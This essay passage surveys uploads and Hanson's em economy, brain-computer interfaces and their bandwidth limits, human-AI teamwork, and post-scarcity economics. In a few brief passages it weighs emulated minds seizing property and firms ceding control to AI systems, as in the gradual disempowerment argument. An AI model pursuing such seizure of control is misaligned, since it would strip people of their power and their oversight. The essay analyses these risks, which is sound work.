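Governments might forbid copying. Hanson thought a ban would fail unless every country joined it and watched its citizens very closely, since any country that allowed copying would grow faster. He argued that delay would make matters worse, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The change would then be more sudden, and the first few uploads would have a larger advantage over everyone else. But a government that employed Shulman's loyal copies as police could enforce a ban far better than any present government.

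Caplan doubted that growth would be fast enough to matter so much. Hanson's forecast that the economy would double monthly rests partly on his earlier estimates of how growth sped up under farming and industry, and partly on machines that copy themselves. Existing 3D printers could make about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Caplan replied that zoning laws alone could prevent such growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson answered that someone could have said the same before farming and before industry. Even without monthly doubling, the wage argument requires only that people can copy ems faster than demand for their work grows.

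Caplan also questioned whether biological humans would retire comfortably. Hanson hoped ems would respect human property because they relied on the same laws and banks, much as workers today do not rob pensioners. Caplan objected that a hundred generations of ems might pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything, the chance of a seizure within the year would be about 40 percent. Hanson said he had offered only a reasonable hope. Caplan himself expected docile ems who would never rebel, and made the calculation to show what Hanson's premises implied.

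### Machines built for the job

All of this assumes that uploads arrive while human-like labour is still scarce. In a talk that shares its title with his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained why he expected this. He had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had moved towards human ability over the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, whereas he thought uploads might take about one.

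That estimate looks much less plausible now that public models can finish long pieces of skilled work, as METR's tests showed, while nobody has uploaded a human being. Moravec expected intelligent machines to come first and people to try to catch up afterwards, and that order now seems far more likely than Hanson's.

If AI that could do the same work arrived before uploads, there would probably be no market for uploads as workers. Suppose a program trained on contracts does an hour of the lawyer's work for 50 cents. The wage falls to 50 cents, but her copies still need $4 an hour, so nobody makes any. Cheaper chips wouldn't help her, since they make the program cheaper too. A copied brain also runs everything the original did, including the parts that kept a body upright, and Hanson assumes that nobody understands it well enough to strip it down for the job. If engineers ever did, the result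 would be closer to a designed machine than to a person. In 1994 Hanson accepted that the upload era would end once AI of human ability was cheap enough. He allowed in a footnote that the computers of the time might already be able to run a slow AI contract lawyer.

Moravec reached much the same conclusion in 1992. *Three arguments against the singularity* quotes a passage in which he imagines most of the inhabited universe as a computer network shared by uploaded humans and streamlined artificial minds, and expects the humans to fare poorly.

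The wage argument applies to AI workers too. It requires only that someone can copy a capable worker cheaply, and an AI system meets that condition more easily than a brain does. Shulman's argument also applies. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) stated it for intelligent software in general. Developers who choose a program's dispositions would not have to search for a person who accepts deletion. *Superintelligence 18*, part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, raises the possibility that AI workers would live much like slaves and that selection would make them enjoy it. If such workers can suffer, their welfare might matter more than that of the relatively few humans.

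If the minds were designed rather than copied from humans, nearly everything Hanson inferred from ems being human would no longer apply, including their marriages, clans and long retirements. His main reason for hoping that humans would keep their property would also be weaker, because ems would have human friends and expect to retire themselves, whereas a designed mind might have no such ties.

Uploads could still exist as people who live on their savings. Running the lawyer at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. If she had $500,000 earning 4 percent a year, she could run one copy of herself indefinitely without working, but not two. The number of uploads would then depend on who owned the machines' output and what the law allowed. Karnofsky's questions about rights and permanent rulers would matter more than Hanson's about wages. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to come first and make digital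 people possible soon afterwards.

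## People merged with computers and with one another

Some people hope to keep up with machines without leaving their bodies, as uploading would require, by merging with computers or with one another. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer route to the singularity than a separate AI, because people would take part in the change. After reviewing his own proposals, he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options.

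People use the word "merging" for at least three arrangements:

- Close use of tools: a person works with a computer or a network through the ordinary senses, hands and voice.
- Implants: a person has a brain-computer interface inside the body.
- Shared minds: two or more brains exchange thoughts directly, perhaps until it is unclear where one person ends and the next begins.

Advocates sometimes treat different kinds of merger as one project. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge" that people might plug electrodes into their brains, or might just become close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merger had already begun with smartphones. He also thought it was probably the best outcome available, because he expected conflict between two species that want the same thing. Friendship with a chatbot is now common, but the person and the machine remain separate.

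### From the noosphere to the global brain

Most of Vinge's proposals for amplification involved tools. He wanted decision software that took as much guidance from its user as it gave. He also suggested that office networks could turn a team into a "combination organism" with its own rules of order, which would keep members' expertise separate from their egos. He thought the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the singularity first.

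The idea that humanity could become one mind is older than computer networks. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a layer of thought that surrounds the Earth as the layer of living things does. He expected it to draw together until human minds converged on what he called the Omega Point. In *Metaman* (1993), a less theological book, Gregory Stock argued that people and their machines, crops and livestock already make up a single organism, with trade as its circulation. Vinge told Finney and colleagues that he expected this route to lead to a very "gentle" takeoff. He recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought it had happened centuries ago.

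Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, proposed that a web of linked pages could learn much as a brain does, where connections between neurons that are often active together grow stronger. He and his colleague Johan Bollen built a small web of 150 common nouns. Visitors moved from each word to the one they thought most closely related, and the program strengthened the links they used and added likely shortcuts. The web gradually came to reflect its visitors' shared associations. Heylighen hoped that the whole World Wide Web could learn this way and become a "global brain". Search engines and recommendation systems now do something similar on a vast scale, though companies often tune them to sell things.

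Damien Sullivan argued on the 1998 mailing list that language, money and law had already produced superhuman minds, such as the organisation behind the Moon landing. He thought direct links between brains would change little above the level of the individual. They might not even prevent stupid decisions, since a single brain makes many mistakes even though its parts are very well connected.

If a market counts as a mind, though, greater minds than ours have driven progress for centuries, and the singularity is no longer a future event. Sullivan accepted that conclusion. Most people would say that a market is many minds that communicate, and the difference between that and a single mind seems to depend largely on how much information they exchange.

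### Why bandwidth matters

The two halves of a human brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits per second. If each fibre carried that much, the halves could exchange 2 billion bits per second, though the true figure is probably lower because many fibres must carry overlapping signals. Spoken English carries about 13 bits per second, so the two halves of one brain could exchange information about 150 million times faster than two people talking.

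Surgeons have sometimes cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. The patients behave normally most of the time, but careful tests can show the two halves acting on different information. This suggests that two thinking systems must exchange a lot of information to act as one mind. It also fits Vinge's suggestion that bandwidth might one day help to tell self from other.

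A person with a narrow link to a fast machine is like a manager with a large staff. Suppose she supervises a thousand AI agents, each writing as fast as a skilled typist, at 10 bits per second, for a total of 10,000 bits per second. Zheng and Meister put the speed of reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so even if she read without pause, she could take in less than half a percent of what they wrote. She would still be in charge, but the agents would do almost all of the thinking.

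### How fast people and implants are

In 1993, Vinge thought a direct link to the brain might be feasible at low data rates. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about 1 million bits per second.

Zheng and Meister collected nearly a century of measurements of human performance. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so they ignored how hard a typist hits each key. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes 10 bits per second. Champions at the video game StarCraft also manage about 10 bits per second, and people who memorise packs of cards about 18. One estimate for speech in 17 languages is higher, at 39, largely because it takes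 less account of how predictable language is. Ten is therefore a rough average, but nobody in the survey reached Vinge's 100.

He may have been counting differently. Computers traditionally store each character as 8 bits, which makes 100 bits per second equal to 150 words a minute, close to ordinary conversation. At 1 bit per character, it would be 1,200 words a minute.

The best interfaces are still slower than conversation. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man who was paralysed and barely able to speak because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, and he kept a full-time job.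 He communicated almost 2 million words at an average of 56 a minute, and rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

The record for a brain–computer interface that decodes speech is 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Healthy people type about 36 words a minute on a phone. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* relays results that Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk co-founded, reported in January 2026, when it had 21 participants.

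| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken English | 160 | 13 | Healthy speakers |
| Skilled typing | 120 | 10 | Healthy typists |
| Speech interface, small vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 | One patient |
| Speech interface at home, 125,000 words | 56 | 4.7 | One patient |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | Up to 40 | 3.3 | Some of 21 participants |
| Cursor, Card and colleagues | | 2.9 | The same home user |
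| Neuralink cursor | | 8 to 10, and over 10 for one person | Several of 21 participants |

The rates for words assume 1 bit per character. Researchers measure cursor control differently, by asking the user to hit random targets. In a grid of 65 squares, for example, they usually count each correct choice as 6 bits, so one correct choice every two seconds is 3 bits per second. A healthy person with a mouse manages 8 to 10 bits per second by Neuralink's count. The best implants have therefore brought paralysed people up to the normal range for a cursor, but not far beyond it.

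Brain implants are moving steadily towards ordinary medical use. American regulators cleared Neuralink in November to begin a larger trial, according to Dent (2026) in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have participated so far and that the implant is still experimental.

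Brain implants already record data much faster than their users can communicate through them. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists Neuralink's implant with 1,024 electrodes and a raw data rate of 2 million to 25 million bits per second. That rate exceeds Vinge's figure for the optic nerve, although the optic nerve carries signals into the brain and the implant mainly reads them out. A user who moves a cursor at 10 bits per second gets one useful bit for every 200,000 or more that the implant records.

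In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains the gap by distinguishing between the capacity of the interface, the brain states that a computer can recognise in the recording, and what a person chooses to express. More electrodes increase capacity and usually improve recognition. But detecting a word in someone's brain doesn't show whether he wants to say it. He might be reading it, suppressing it or considering it among several others. He has to select and confirm what he means, and that may take about as long however many electrodes he has.

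### Would a wider link make anyone cleverer?

Musk has said that he wants a high-bandwidth interface "such that we can be symbiotic with AI", because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could handle.

Their best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The player studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and turns the faces from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, while barely using his fingers. Turning the cube took him about as long as studying it, whereas studying should have been much faster if slow hands were the main obstacle.

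According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that neural engineering might never get past the limit on conscious thought. Jiang is more cautious because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and regards the speed of any hidden stream of thought as an open question. Data from patients with implants can't answer it yet because the devices may be limiting their speed.

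The limit on output is also a poor measure of the quality of thought. A chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, whether he is a beginner or the world champion. Ray Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud, which will then serve as further layers. A person merged in this way might still speak at 13 bits per second but have far better things to say. The connection inside the head would have to carry an enormous amount of data, as the natural one between the brain's two halves does, but nobody would need to put that data into words.

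Kurzweil's proposal is the most plausible form of the hope, but it requires a machine that can exchange signals with the cortex as another part of the brain would. Nobody knows how to build one. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) report in *From Neurons to Conversation* that speech interfaces can lose accuracy over time, often need retraining, and transfer poorly from one person to another. Sending signals into the brain is harder still. Zheng and Meister note that after decades of work on retinal implants, all the patients remained legally blind. In 2025 a newer retinal implant with 378 pixels, called PRIMA, let most of the patients who completed its trial read letters again, but that is far from a megabit. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with plans to reach neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. If it succeeds,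 it will widen the channel, but engineers will still have to learn which signals to send.

Vinge foresaw this difficulty, writing that just sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection. If he was right, the first people to merge fully with machines would be connected as embryos, before they could consent.

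### Brains linked to brains

The best-known experiment on joined human minds is BrainNet. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, linked five groups of three people, who played a game like Tetris without speaking or moving:

1. Two "Senders" saw the whole screen and decided whether the falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two lights, which flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which.
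2. A magnetic coil stimulated the visual cortex of the "Receiver", who couldn't see the bottom of the screen. A flash of light meant "turn" and no flash meant "don't".
3. The Receiver chose by looking at a light too. The Senders saw the result and could send a second round of advice.

The groups got 81 percent of the blocks right, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also secretly reversed one Sender's answers in 10 of the 16 trials, and the Receivers learned to rely on the other Sender.

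Each message was a single yes or no, and even the reliable Senders conveyed only about a third of a bit per decision on average. The Receiver saw a flash and knew what it stood for, much as he would have understood a nod, without sharing anyone's thoughts.

Animal experiments have used implanted electrodes, which carry more information than sensors outside the skull. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment that linked the brains of several rats and used them to solve computing problems, including a simple weather forecast. The rats did not know that they were forecasting the weather or working together. In another experiment, three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm, but no signals passed back into their brains. Both experiments combined the output of several brains, but as far as anyone can tell, they did not merge the animals' minds.

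*Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey by communications engineers, describes plans for an "Internet of Brains" and predicts that faster wireless networks will make it practical. Such a network may eventually need that speed, but BrainNet sent so little data that a telegraph wire could have carried it. The current limit is how fast information can be moved into and out of the brain.

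The closest thing to a shared mind arose naturally, in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses. Their family reports that each can see through the other's eyes. When Krista ate ketchup, Tatiana, who dislikes it, tried to scrape it off her own tongue. Doctors who flashed a light into one girl's eyes reported a response in the other's brain.

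Researchers have published little controlled testing of the twins, so nobody knows how much passes between them. They have different tastes and personalities, and the people around them treat them as two individuals. Their case suggests that people can share some sensations and still be separate people. It also fits Vinge's guess about embryos, because the twins' brains were connected as they developed.

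### What a person adds to a stronger machine

People who merged with computers would have a real part in the singularity only if they contributed something. The longest record of people working with computers in this way comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both he and his opponent could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer mattered more than the strength of either partner. Kevin Kelly reported that human-computer teams won 53 games at a 2014 event and computers alone won 42, though these totals depend partly on how many of each took part.

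Chess programs have since become so strong that overruling one is usually a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws. People remained useful partners to chess programs for at least 17 years after a machine beat the world champion, but they did not remain useful indefinitely.

Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations, a unit of how widely scores spread. On average, teams of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better partner alone. Teams outperformed the stronger partner by 0.46 when that partner was the person, but scored 0.54 lower when it was the AI.

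Two tasks from one set of experiments show why. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. If the partners' mistakes on the reviews were independent, they would have disagreed about nearly half of them, and the AI would have been right in 69 percent of those disagreements. Someone with no special reason to trust his own judgement should therefore have accepted the AI's answer every time. People who are worse at a task also seem to be worse at knowing when they are right.

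Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents gather 420 papers on generative systems, which write text or make images. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and results varied widely. Teams did better when the partners divided the work than when both did all of it.

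Neither analysis covers tasks that a person and a machine can do only together, and published experiments don't test the best current models. But as models get stronger, the unfavourable case should become more common. A person can still contribute by deciding what the work is for. This role is valuable and needs very little bandwidth, but it is closer to ownership than to merging.

### An enhanced elite and the loss of the individual

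One of Vinge's early readers objected that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took the objection seriously. He wrote that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human mind with "fang and talon" at its core. Hal Finney worried about "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can while others hang back, until society breaks apart. Gregory Benford thought that most of humanity would not take part at all, and that the few who did would still need power and supplies, which they would have to protect from the envy of everyone else.

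If everybody joined, individuality would be at risk. Teilhard's admirers welcome the idea of a single being that includes all of us. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, the novelist David Brin said he had never found it appealing, at least in the usual version, where the being absorbs everyone and then thinks one thought at a time. His novel *Earth* offers an alternative in which people remain individuals and also contribute to a new layer of planetary consciousness.

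Brin's version makes better use of people. At 10 bits per second each, 8.3 billion people thinking about different things can make choices at a combined rate of 83 billion bits per second. A being that had only one thought at a time would waste nearly all of that capacity. Slow links between people also protect individuals without any planning, because people who can exchange only a few bits per second have to do most of their thinking separately.

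Wider links would remove that protection. People could then stay separate only if they were free to refuse a closer connection and could afford to do so. If those who merged more fully did better work for less money, the rest would face the same pressure as Hanson's uploads.

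## A world in which machines provide everything

People could also leave the work to machines without copying their brains or connecting them to anything. Aristotle wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and the heads of the largest AI companies now often describe such a future. The hard questions are who would get what the machines made and what people would do with their time.

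### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote the classic account of such a world during the Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He thought that, barring major wars and a large rise in population, humanity would by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or be within sight of a solution.

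Keynes was right that incomes would rise. British income per person is already about four and a half times its 1930 level. People mostly remember his 1930 essay for the fifteen-hour week, which has not arrived. Full-time employees in Britain work about 37 hours, down from about 48. But Keynes suggested fifteen hours largely because he thought people would, for ages to come, need some work to be content. He wanted society to share out whatever work was left in three-hour shifts.

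Someone on average pay could now work fifteen hours a week and still live at about 1.8 times the 1930 standard, yet few people try. Keynes anticipated one explanation by distinguishing absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we satisfy only by having more than they do. He thought absolute needs might soon be met, but relative needs could be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky argued in *Labor's Paradise Lost* (Project Syndicate, 2012) that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That can't fully explain why few people work less, since well-paid professionals did receive the gains and tend to work longer hours than other people.

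Keynes viewed the coming age of leisure with some dread. He thought people had evolved to strive, and that removing the need for it within a few decades might cause something like a general nervous breakdown. He saw the idle rich of his day as the first people to live this way, and thought most of them had failed badly at it.

### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described such a world in detail in his novels about the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people spread through the galaxy. *A few notes on The Culture* (1994) explains how it works. Factories run themselves, and human labour is indistinguishable from play. Machines well below the level of consciousness can do any job, so conscious machines are spared drudgery too. People live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and have glands that release drugs on command. There are no laws, and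 people respond to bad behaviour with social exclusion, such as no longer inviting the offender to parties.

AIs called Minds run the starships, on which humans rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Banks did not think comfort would be enough for them. He wrote that people hate to feel useless as well as exploited. The Culture therefore has a section called Contact, which does good works among less fortunate civilisations. This lets everyone at home feel useful at second hand, but only as long as such civilisations exist.

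### What the heads of the laboratories expect

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, praised the Culture's values as a winning strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. He wasn't very worried about whether people would find meaning, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and he enjoys swimming and video games although others are far better at them. He found the economic question harder. He thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, would probably be only a small part of the answer. He also imagined an economy in which AI systems choose what to reward people for and distribute resources accordingly, on principles that derive ultimately from human values. He admitted that nobody had yet described a good arrangement.

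Amodei is more anxious in his 2026 essays. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* suggested that AI might raise economic growth to 10 to 20 percent a year. At those rates, Keynes's eightfold gain would take 11 to 22 years. But Amodei repeated his forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farming, people moved to factories and then to offices. He expects changing jobs to be harder this time because AI will also be good at the new jobs, and developers can train the next model on the tasks the last one did badly. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

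Sam Altman was more cheerful in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, as robots built more robots and the cost of intelligence fell towards that of electricity. He wrote that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for a thousand queries would cost about 3.4 cents. He thought people would still find jobs. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would consider many of our jobs fake, he argued, and we might think the same of our descendants' jobs, which would feel very important to them. Altman also wrote that we are "past the event horizon", borrowing a phrase Vinge had used for a point that nobody could see past. Altman nevertheless described life beyond it, where people still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

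Elon Musk forecasts that work will be optional in under 20 years and that everyone will have a "universal high income", which will leave no reason to save (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He has also predicted a future without money. The investor Vinod Khosla answered that money would stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). At a White House event in September, Musk argued that AI would increase the demand for human labour (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that work will be optional, unless many people choose jobs they don't need.

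### What machines could not make plentiful

Machines could in time make almost anything cheap if producing it takes only common materials, energy and work. That includes food, clothes, most medicines, legal advice, and the walls and roof of a house. Machines can't make more of the things that people value for being rare or for coming from a particular person.

Suppose a lake has 100 building plots on its shore. A house there costs $500,000, of which $300,000 pays for construction and $200,000 for the plot. The average household earns $50,000 a year. Then machines take over all labour. The cost of construction falls to $3,000, and household income, wherever it comes from, rises tenfold to $500,000. The lake still has 100 plots. If families still offer the same share of their income for a plot, it will cost $2 million, and the house and plot together will cost about four times as much as before.

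Building a house used to cost a household six years' income and now costs about two days' income, but the land still costs four years' income. The land might cost more than before, because families who can get nearly everything else for almost nothing have more left to bid with. If some households' incomes rise much faster than others', those households will get the plots.

In Iain M. Banks's fiction, the Culture solves the general shortage of land by living mostly on Orbitals, rings ten million kilometres around that spin to imitate gravity. Banks calculated that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface, or 30,000 Earths' worth of room in total. He conceded that no material may be strong enough to build them. Even then, Orbitals could not provide more of a particular place, such as the lake where someone grew up or the one near her friends.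 A perfect simulation of that place would satisfy some people and not others.

Status would stay scarce even if machines provided every material good. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how few people have them. No increase in output can put more than half of all people above the median. But a society can create more kinds of status. A town with a hundred clubs, for example, can have a hundred champions, each concerned only with their own club. In Iain M. Banks's fiction, the Culture diverts megalomaniacs into elaborate games. It also keeps order by withholding party invitations, which works only if invitations are still scarce.

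Human attention is also in fixed supply. If everyone gives two hours a day to strangers, the average person can't receive more than two hours from strangers, and if a few performers take most of it, nearly everyone else receives very little. Machines can listen for as long as anybody likes, but people may or may not accept them as a substitute. Altman thinks we are made to care about other people and not much about machines. Amodei is less sure, because his sister found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her during a difficult pregnancy. Both could be right, since someone who is ill mainly wants a correct diagnosis and some patience, while a friend's visit matters because the friend chose to come.

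### Who would receive the income

In most rich countries, somewhat more than half of national income goes to people for their work. If machines did all the work, that money would go to the owners of machines, land and other property. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 percent of all wealth and the richest tenth about 76 percent. Keynes illustrated compound interest with the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested from the treasure Francis Drake had taken from Spain. He estimated that every pound Drake brought home in 1580 had become £100,000 by 1930. His example also shows that the gains from a long boom go to whoever holds the investments.

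It is less clear which owners would do best. If machines can build more machines, competition should push the price of their services down towards the cost of running them, as it did for the program that drafted contracts for 50 cents. Much of the income would then go to people who own what machines can't copy, such as land, minerals, sites for power stations, and patents, so the lakeside plot might be a better investment than the robot factory. But a few companies may be able to keep competitors out, which is closer to what Amodei expects. He imagines AI and chip companies with $3 trillion in yearly revenue and a value of $30 trillion, and personal fortunes well into the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2 percent of American output, which would be $600 billion today. Musk already had more than that in January 2026, about $700 billion.

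Some writers doubt that wages would vanish. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that engines replaced horses because the two were perfect substitutes, and that people differ from AI in more ways than horses differed from engines. People can also use new technology to get more done, which horses can't, and AI's owners will spend some of their gains on things other people make. Economists add the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is worse at everything can trade by doing what he is least bad at.

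Comparative advantage ensures that people can trade their work, but not that they can live on what it pays, as the same post acknowledges. If a machine does an hour of bookkeeping for one cent, a human bookkeeper can earn at most one cent for the same work. Amodei adds that when machines are thousands of times more productive, dealing with a person may be more trouble than the person's work is worth. The argument about spending is better, but it depends on how many people own the machines. If 1 percent of the population owned them all, each owner would have to employ 99 other people to keep everyone in work.

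So most of the proposals would give people an income that doesn't depend on wages:

- **Cash.** A basic income, paid for by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains, is one of Amodei's suggestions.
- **Ownership.** A public fund could hold shares for all citizens, or each citizen could have an account of her own. Altman, who used to favour fixed cash payments, said in May 2026 that these alone would not be enough, according to Knight, and he now supports public wealth funds.
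- **Computing power.** Under Altman's "universal basic compute", everyone would receive a share of AI capacity.
- **Jobs.** The state could guarantee work to anyone who wants it.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it recommends training grants, insurance against lower wages, and letting existing investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, the priority is larger unemployment benefits. For unprecedented unemployment, it mentions basic income and shared ownership, though with less certainty. American unemployment is still below the lowest of these levels.

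Paying everyone an income looks affordable in the United States. Output is about $30 trillion a year, or roughly $88,000 per person. If machines doubled it and the government paid out a fifth of the total, each person would receive about $35,000 a year. A legislature could cut this payment in any budget, but would find it harder to confiscate shares that people owned. People might sell their shares for very little, though, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. A common fund that nobody can sell avoids this risk. None of these schemes helps people in countries that have no AI companies to tax.

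### People whom nobody needs

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even a generous settlement might not last, because the people who lived on it would have lost the means to defend it. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
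2. AI can take over these roles, and organisations that let it do so will outcompete those that don't.
3. As the dependence ends, so does the pressure to serve people, and a loss of influence in one area weakens them in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can, for example, spend their profits on changing the law.

If machines provide everything, people could lose political power even if no machine rebels and nobody plans it. Oil states are a partial precedent, since a ruler whose money comes from oil has less reason to listen to taxpayers. Amodei shares the concern and thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population to run.

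Owners might lose control too. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture that gives only its author's views, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest its capital better than any human could. If the firm's managers only slow it down, competition gives them a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems. Once most firms have done this, the market may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. The author thinks humans could still benefit enormously if the machines valued them highly.

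Norway is a good counterexample to the comparison with oil states. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and its democracy is very healthy. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Hanson's example of pensioners is another counterexample, since governments hesitate to cut the pensions of people who vote. But pensioners also have working children who expect to retire one day, and nobody would have working children in a world without jobs.

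A more technical reply is that loyal AI advisers would prevent the slide. If everyone had an adviser as capable as any company's, these advisers could warn people about laws that would harm them and help them organise against those laws. This would help a great deal with ignorance and poor coordination, but less with weak bargaining power, because an adviser can't give people something to bargain with. People who want shares in the machines or stronger constitutional rights would therefore do better to demand them while employers and governments still need their work.

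Banks protected his citizens differently. Ships and habitats in space are self-sufficient, so the people on them can leave a government they dislike, and anyone in the Culture can propose a vote on anything. But machines carry out most of the decisions, and human freedom depends on the Minds liking humans, which they do because Banks wrote them that way.

### Purpose without necessity

If people kept both their income and their influence, they would still have to find something to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that everything has gone well and that human effort has no practical use. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could live with this fairly easily if their culture taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation.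 In deep redundancy, leisure activities also lose their practical purpose. People would not need to go running if tiny robots exercised their muscles while they slept, or to study Italian if an AI could edit it into their brains.

The philosopher John Danaher reached the same problem through the idea of achievement. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he worried that automation severs the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines find every cure, no human can be proud of having found one. His solution is a life built largely around games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits had defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but that would defeat the purpose of playing. Games exercise skill, courage and cooperation without having to be useful.

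Some sources of meaning depend on human effort being necessary, and superior machines would take these away. They include feeding a family, curing the sick and making a discovery first, which all require that the job would otherwise go undone. Such sources matter a lot in some philosophical accounts. Bostrom concedes that life in his utopia would lack a crucial ingredient on Thaddeus Metz's theory, which holds that a meaningful life must actually produce something good. But he asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good that is already there. Pleasure, art and friendship don't depend on necessity either. Bostrom also offers tea as a renewable source of enjoyment, since the 162,330th cup may be as good as the ones a century earlier.

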